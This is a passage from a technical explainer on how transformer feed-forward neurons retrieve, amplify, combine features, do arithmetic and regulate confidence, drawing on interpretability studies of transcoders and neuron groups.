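which raises the reading along France by 1 and leaves the reading along Paris unchanged. The output needs a similar correction. If the block writes only France, with strength 1, its output has a dot product of 0.6 with Paris and looks like retrieval. The solution is to fit the output as a combination αf + βp, which here gives α = 1 and β = 0.

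Normalisation can make a perfectly graded neuron seem to level off. Suppose the France component of the stream has length 5 and the rest of the stream, at right angles to it, has length 10. Raising the France component to 10, 20 and 40 raises its share of the total length from 0.45 to 0.71, 0.89 and 0.97, so the last doubling barely changes what the block receives. Plotting the output against the normalised reading avoids this problem, as does shrinking an unrelated component of the stream to keep the total length constant. Establishing amplification would also require checking that France's share is larger after the block than before it.

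One could take France and Paris directions from differences between residual streams on matched prompts, then set their strengths within the range found in ordinary text. Testing 25 combinations on 500 texts requires only 12,500 evaluations of a single block per position. Some combinations, such as strong Paris without France, may be rare in real text. Swapping in activations from real prompts that come close to these combinations would show whether the block behaves differently on the artificial inputs.

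The shape of the curves would also show whether the block responds gradually or switches on at a threshold. The direction of the block's output would be a separate result, so graded retrieval and on-off amplification would both be possible.

A real block may not match any single row of the table. Oh and colleagues found that the output of the middle blocks in their models mostly opposes the directions those blocks read, while the studies of recall found that early blocks add attributes of the subject. If a block does both, increasing the France component of its input would lower its output along France and raise its output along Paris, and the experiment would measure the size of each effect.

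## Combining features, arithmetic and confidence

Neurons that retrieve and neurons that amplify both respond to a direction already in the residual stream. Other patterns have to be computed from their parts. For example, the stream may contain separate directions for "soap" and "opera" but none for the phrase "soap opera", so a feed-forward block has to combine the two to detect the phrase. Feed-forward blocks also add numbers and change how confident a prediction is, and neither closely resembles retrieval or amplification.

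### Detecting two features together

Suppose attention has copied "soap" to the position of "opera", the two directions are at right angles, and a neuron should write "television drama" only when both are present. An ungated neuron can use a threshold, like the hypothetical neuron for "Michael" and "Jordan", while a gated neuron can multiply the two strengths:

| Strength of "soap" | Strength of "opera" | ReLU(soap + opera − 1) | Swish(soap) × opera |
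|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.52 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.27 |

A very strong reading for "soap" activates the threshold neuron even when the rest of the phrase is absent. The gated neuron avoids this error, although it responds slightly when both readings are negative. It also needs no bias, which matters because models such as Llama and OLMo have none.

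Both neurons write a direction orthogonal to everything they read, so classifying neurons by cosine would put them in the orthogonal-output class, along with any neuron that retrieves Paris from France. They also fit the definition of retrieval. But their main computation is detecting "soap opera", since a linear map could write "television drama" if the stream already had a "soap opera" direction.

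The line between combining two features and detecting one isn't sharp. When the gate is wide open, Swish barely changes the gate reading, and the activation is roughly

(g · x)(r · x) = ¼ [((g + r) · x)² − ((g − r) · x)²]

This gives (16 − 0)/4 = 4 when both words have strength 2, and (4 − 4)/4 = 0 when only "soap" is present at that strength. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* therefore treats a strongly active gated neuron as a detector of the single direction g + r, and uses a different direction for negative activations. The same neuron can be described as multiplying "soap" by "opera" or as detecting "soap opera", and the better description depends on whether the rest of the model uses g and r separately.

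In trained models, feed-forward blocks seem to bind words into phrases. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) split the vector at each position into contributions from the text's tokens and compared their sizes before and after the feed-forward computation. In BERT's first layer, one of the largest increases was in the contribution of "soap" to the vector at "opera". In GPT-2's first layer, the pairs with the largest increases included "stud" with "ies" and "begin" with "ning".

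This method measures how much "soap" influences the result, not what the block writes, so a neuron that only amplified "soap" would raise the same score. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that the residual connection and normalisation around the block partly cancel the block's effect.

### Arithmetic from partial rules

Language models can answer "226 − 68 =" in a single forward pass. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four models do this, mainly Llama 3 8B, whose tokeniser represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. A few attention heads copy the two numbers to the position of the equals sign. From layer 16 onwards, a linear classifier can read the answer from the residual stream at that position. The model still answered correctly when the researchers kept only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late feed-forward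 layer and replaced the rest with their average activations.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One in layer 24 is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its write vector raises the scores of the tokens in that range. Others respond to an even operand, or to results with a particular remainder. No single rule gives the answer, but the rules can add up to it. For 226 − 68, three hypothetical neurons that each raise scores by 1 would be enough to put 158 first:

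| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. That figure is somewhat inflated, because they wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons, and a match required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activate a neuron and those the rule covers. The ablations are better evidence. Removing the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts.

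Prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, so its mistakes don't come from a shortage of rules. On the prompts it got wrong, those neurons together raised the correct answer's score slightly less.

It is less clear how many of these neurons help compute the answer and how many strengthen an answer that is already there. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied the same model in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* and found that a linear classifier could read the answer more than half the time by layer 19. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is later, in layer 24. It might compute the range from the two operands, or it might detect an answer near 158 and add to the scores of all the numbers around it. Plotting its activation against the operands can't distinguish these possibilities, because the operands determine the answer.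 A test that could distinguish them is to remove the answer's direction from the stream just before layer 24 and check whether the neuron still activates.

### The same sums in words and code

Naganna and colleagues tested whether the same neurons compute the answer when an arithmetic problem is written in symbols, as a word problem or as a line of Python. The format greatly affected accuracy. Llama 3 8B got 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words.

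For each format, the researchers ranked neurons by how much patching them changed the answer, then selected those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the late layers preserved nearly all the signal for the correct answer once the circuits included roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons destroyed much of that signal, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

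The researchers then took arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With circuits of about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that the formats share one circuit and that failures come from its activations.

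The copying experiment is weaker evidence about the cause of the failures than these figures suggest. By the late layers, the copied activations already encode much of the answer, so copying them would repair the output wherever the error began, including in the attention heads that fetch the operands. The experiment does show that these neurons can express an answer in any of the three formats.

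The neurons' roles were only partly stable. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same rule labels in all three formats. The share was 54% for addition and 20% to 25% for the other operations. The labels still overlapped far more than they would by chance.

### Is an addition table retrieval or calculation?

Another account of arithmetic involves no rules about ranges at all. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, so that part of the representation turns like a clock hand as the number grows. A model can then add two numbers by adding angles:

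cos(θ(a + b)) = cos(θa) cos(θb) − sin(θa) sin(θb)

With a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees. For 6 + 8, the right side is (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, which is the cosine for 14.

Gated neurons suit this formula. Since Swish(z) − Swish(−z) = z, two neurons with opposite gate vectors and opposite write vectors compute an exact product, and four neurons compute the formula's whole right side, ignoring normalisation. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined individual blocks and neurons in GPT-J, whose blocks are ungated and would have to approximate the products. They interpret GPT-J's components as either building the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b, or using the a + b helix to produce the answer.

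Llama 3.1 8B uses such periodic features even when numbers are implicit. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it, for example, which month comes six months after August. The model adds six and eight to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents months in a circle and could move halfway round. The features it uses have periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary addition, rather than 12. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 layer-18 neurons, which the model also uses for hours and weekdays.

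These periods identify only the last digit, since they give the same result for 4, 14 and 24, so the model must get the approximate size another way. Naganna and colleagues summarise a finding from circuit tracing, a method that maps a model's computation using a more readable stand-in for its feed-forward blocks, that the model processes coarse and fine numerical information along two paths. For 47 + 28, if the coarse path narrowed the answer to the seventies and the fine path gave a last digit of 5, only 75 would remain.

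The partial rules and the waves may often be two descriptions of the same neurons. A wave with a period of 2 separates even from odd results, and one with a period of 10 that peaks at results ending in 5 looks like a rule for that digit. But a neuron that stores "7 and 8 give 5" should be active only for that pair of last digits, while a wave that peaks at 5 is still at 81% of its peak value for results ending in 4 or 6.

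If the fine path is a table of last digits, it needs only 100 entries, whereas a table of every sum below 1,000 needs 500,500. Using an entry would be retrieval, because the entry detects a pair of digits and writes a third. Answering 47 + 28 would still be calculation, because the model can get it right without having stored that sum. Children do something similar when they memorize 7 + 8 = 15 and then carry the one. So both terms can apply, retrieval to looking up the last digit and calculation to working out the whole sum.

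The trigonometric version has no entries to retrieve, because none of its neurons stores anything specific to 7 or 8 and the same weights are used for every pair of numbers. Amplification can't explain where the answer comes from in either version, since "75" isn't in the prompt, but it may well explain what some of the later neurons do with the answer.

### Neurons that make a prediction less certain

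A feed-forward neuron can also change a prediction without favouring any token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a group of such neurons in the last layer. Their write vectors are unusually long, which training normally discourages, yet projecting these vectors onto the vocabulary shows almost no effect on any token's score.

These neurons work through the final normalisation. Take a stream with three dimensions and two tokens with the output vectors (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), so that neither token's score depends on the third dimension. A neuron that writes 6 along the third dimension has this effect:

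| Neuron | Stream | After normalisation | Scores | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | (4, 2, 0) | (1.55, 0.77, 0) | 4.65 and 2.32 | 91% and 9% |
| On | (4, 2, 6) | (0.93, 0.46, 1.39) | 2.78 and 1.39 | 80% and 20% |

The neuron increases the length of the residual stream vector, so normalisation shrinks the vector's other components. The tokens keep the same ranking, but the gaps between their scores narrow. The entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, rises from 0.30 to 0.50 nats. Stolfo and colleagues call neurons like this entropy neurons.

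In GPT-2 Small, whose stream has 768 dimensions, the output matrix maps about a dozen directions to almost zero, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely along these. To check the mechanism, the researchers set neurons to their average activation, once with the normalisation free to change and once with its scale held fixed. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference to the change in loss for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of that change, and in some cases most of it. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

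One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small becomes more active when a passage repeats, which is when the model tends to be most confident. Capping the neuron at its average activation reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. The neuron slightly increases the loss when a confident prediction is right, but prevents a large loss when it is wrong.

An entropy neuron's effect depends on the length of the vector it writes, and hardly at all on which of the directions ignored by the output matrix it writes along. The labels "retrieval" and "suppression" are therefore of little use here. Judged only by its directions, the neuron retrieves, because it detects one thing and writes another, but what it writes carries no content that the output matrix can use. It could also count as a suppressor of every other direction, since it lowers all their shares.

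The researchers also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet this moves the model's predictions closer to overall token frequencies. The model evidently predicts common tokens too often on average, and the neuron corrects this, which would be hard to tell from its effect on any single token.

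### Blocks that help one task and harm another

*More Than Memory* classifies blocks by how scaling their output affects an answer, and its results make the labels look even less like fixed properties. It tested four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on finding information in long texts. The question shared words with the passage containing the answer in the literal version of the task, but had few words in common with it in the semantic version.

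The last block lowered the right answer's lead over the strongest alternative in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. Of the 100 layers in the four models, 60 changed category between the literal and semantic versions, including those that moved into or out of the category for weak or mixed effects. Twenty layers clearly helped on one version and hurt on the other. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, weakening the block in layer 15 made literal retrieval worse and semantic retrieval better.

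*More Than Memory* relates this to the direction of the block's output Δ. If M is the answer's lead and ∇M is its gradient with respect to the stream, then

s = Δ · ∇M

is the rate at which the lead changes as one scales the output up. The value of s was negative for 34 of 35 suppressing blocks and positive for all 18 amplifying ones. This agreement is hardly surprising, because s is the slope of the same curve that defines the categories. It is more informative that this slope predicted the effect of large reductions. On questions about real documents, it explained about 79% of the variance when the researchers cut a block's output by 25% to 75%.

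The categories were also somewhat useful in practice. On such documents, the researchers chose three suppressing blocks using one set of questions, then halved those blocks' outputs on another set. The answer's lead rose by 3.01 on average, compared with 0.13 for random blocks. But in 9 of the larger Qwen model's 32 layers, including the last, removing the output helped and so did doubling it, so neither "amplifier" nor "suppressor" describes those layers.

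A block may suppress the right answer in this sense because it is retrieving something learned in training. Suppose a novel says that the Colosseum stands in Paris, and a question asks where it is in the novel. A block that writes "Rome" there is recalling a fact from training, which lowers the lead of the right answer, "Paris". *More Than Memory* suggests something similar for the last block, which may add likely continuations that compete with the information in the text.

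### Transcoders and what they leave out

So far the units have been neurons and whole blocks, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated patterns is an awkward unit for explaining anything. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced each block with a wider network in which few units are active at a time. For a block with input x and output y, a transcoder computes

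z = ReLU(Ex + b), ŷ = Dz + c

Each entry of z is a feature, with a row of E as its read vector and a column of D as its write vector. Training leaves the language model unchanged and minimises

|y − ŷ|² + λ × (size of z)

The first term pushes the transcoder to match the block's output closely, the second pushes it to use few features, and λ sets the balance between them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer.

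A transcoder never copies its block perfectly. If the block writes (3, 4) and the transcoder writes (3, 3), the difference (0, 1) is output that no feature accounts for. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the usual remedy, which is to add the difference back on each prompt. The model then behaves exactly as before, but the features still don't explain the difference.

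Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the stream at one layer and write to the outputs of that layer's block and all later ones. It then graphs which features contribute to which others on a given prompt. In a related Transformer Circuits Thread study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations and are inhibited by features for familiar people, such as Michael Jordan. The inhibiting features suppress a direction other than the one they detect, so they fit none of the three definitions given at the start. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in a question about an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. They needed activations far above normal levels to get interesting effects, which suggests that the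 graph captures only part of the mechanism.

Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the sequence of steps in a model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a report on a one-week project, shows that they can skip intermediate steps, because they are penalized for active features and going straight to the result activates fewer of them.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested how much of a transcoder is new by examining 13 of them. It found many features whose read and write vectors both closely match a single neuron's. In late layers of Gemma 3, these features accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest, but they were rare in early layers.

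In a transcoder with about a million features, 91% of the features that match a neuron reappeared when the researchers trained again from a different starting point, compared with about 1% of the rest. The rest are so numerous that they still made up just over half of the features that reappeared. Some features that match no neuron are clearly useful. For 76% of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the phrase in the text that activated it most, while for neurons the figure was close to zero.

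When the researchers kept only the most active neurons of each block and added a trained linear correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to its original predictions than with transcoders, even though the blocks' outputs were less accurate. Some of what transcoders reproduce evidently has little effect on predictions.

The connections between features can also be misleading. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) rewrote a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters as 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest connection from the token "IN" to the outputs raised the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. Similarly, a large overlap between read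 and write vectors, as measured by their cosine, may have little effect on real text.

### Neurons that work in groups

A search for groups of neurons found the six that help Llama 3.1 8B choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". The researchers recorded the most influential neurons on ten million prompts, linked those that often appeared together, and divided the resulting network into communities. They then tested each community on new prompts by removing it and, separately, by removing everything else in the same layers.

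The six "an" neurons are spread over six layers between layer 2 and layer 14. On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing all six neurons changed the predictions greatly, with a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". When the researchers instead kept these six, plus four neurons that are important on almost any text, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053.

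Communities of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline, and of at least 12 layers on 3.3%. Common phrases made up 42% of the communities that the researchers classified, and retrieval and computation under 4%. The low figure for retrieval is weak evidence of how common it is, because the researchers looked only at the last position in each prompt and so would have missed most of the early steps in recalling facts about a person or place.

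Groups also differ in how much their members can replace one another. The "an" group tolerates the loss of any one neuron, but removing one neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, looked in the other direction, at what makes a neuron active. Because the stream is a sum, so is a neuron's reading of it. If an earlier component writes u with a varying activation c, they score its influence on a neuron with read vector r as

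(r · u)² × Var(c)

where c already includes the effect of normalisation. A component matters if it writes along what the neuron reads and if its activation varies. In four sizes of GPT-2 and a small Qwen model, they kept the highest-scoring components and replaced the contributions of all others with their averages. With 5% of the components, they could still predict well when a neuron would be active in most layers.

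A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has about 43,000 earlier components, so 5% is still over 2,000, though most of them are inactive on any one input. When the researchers applied the method to every layer at once, the smaller GPT-2 models did not deteriorate much until the share of components kept fell to somewhere between 10% and 5%, while Qwen deteriorated faster below 25%. The results show that the kept components are sufficient, but they don't show that each one is necessary.

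This decomposition could help classify neurons. If the components that activate the "review" neuron mostly write "review" already, the neuron amplifies their output. If they mostly write "description of an e-book", the neuron retrieves the word from its context.

### How the choice of unit changes the verdict

Consider a simplified version of the "an" group. A neuron in layer 5 detects "an" and writes "a vowel comes next". A neuron in layer 12 detects "a vowel comes next" and writes more of it. The verdict depends on where one draws the boundary:

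| Unit | Reads | Writes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron in layer 5 | "an" | "vowel next" | Retrieval |
| Neuron in layer 12 | "vowel next" | "vowel next" | Amplification |
| Both neurons as a group | "an" | "vowel next" | Retrieval |
| One cross-layer feature | "an" | "vowel next", in both layers | Retrieval |

A separate transcoder for each layer could preserve both steps. A cross-layer transcoder can replace them with one feature, which lowers the penalty on active features. The amplification then disappears from the description, although the model hasn't changed. More of the amplification happens within a single unit when the units are larger. Combining components into a larger unit can also make amplification appear, as when two neurons that retrieve each other's directions form a block that amplifies.

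Splitting neurons into features also changes the count. A mixed neuron with an intermediate cosine may separate into one feature that amplifies and another that retrieves. In Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features that match a neuron were active only about a third as often as the neuron, so how a feature is classified applies to a minority of the times the neuron is active.

The strongest of the six neurons in the real "an" group is also the last, in layer 14. It reproduced most of the group's effect on its own, so it doesn't mainly depend on amplifying what the other five wrote. It could still have been amplifying a "vowel next" signal from the layers in between, which were left intact. Removing that signal's direction from the residual stream just before layer 14 would show whether the neuron responds to the word "an" or to a prediction that other components have already made.
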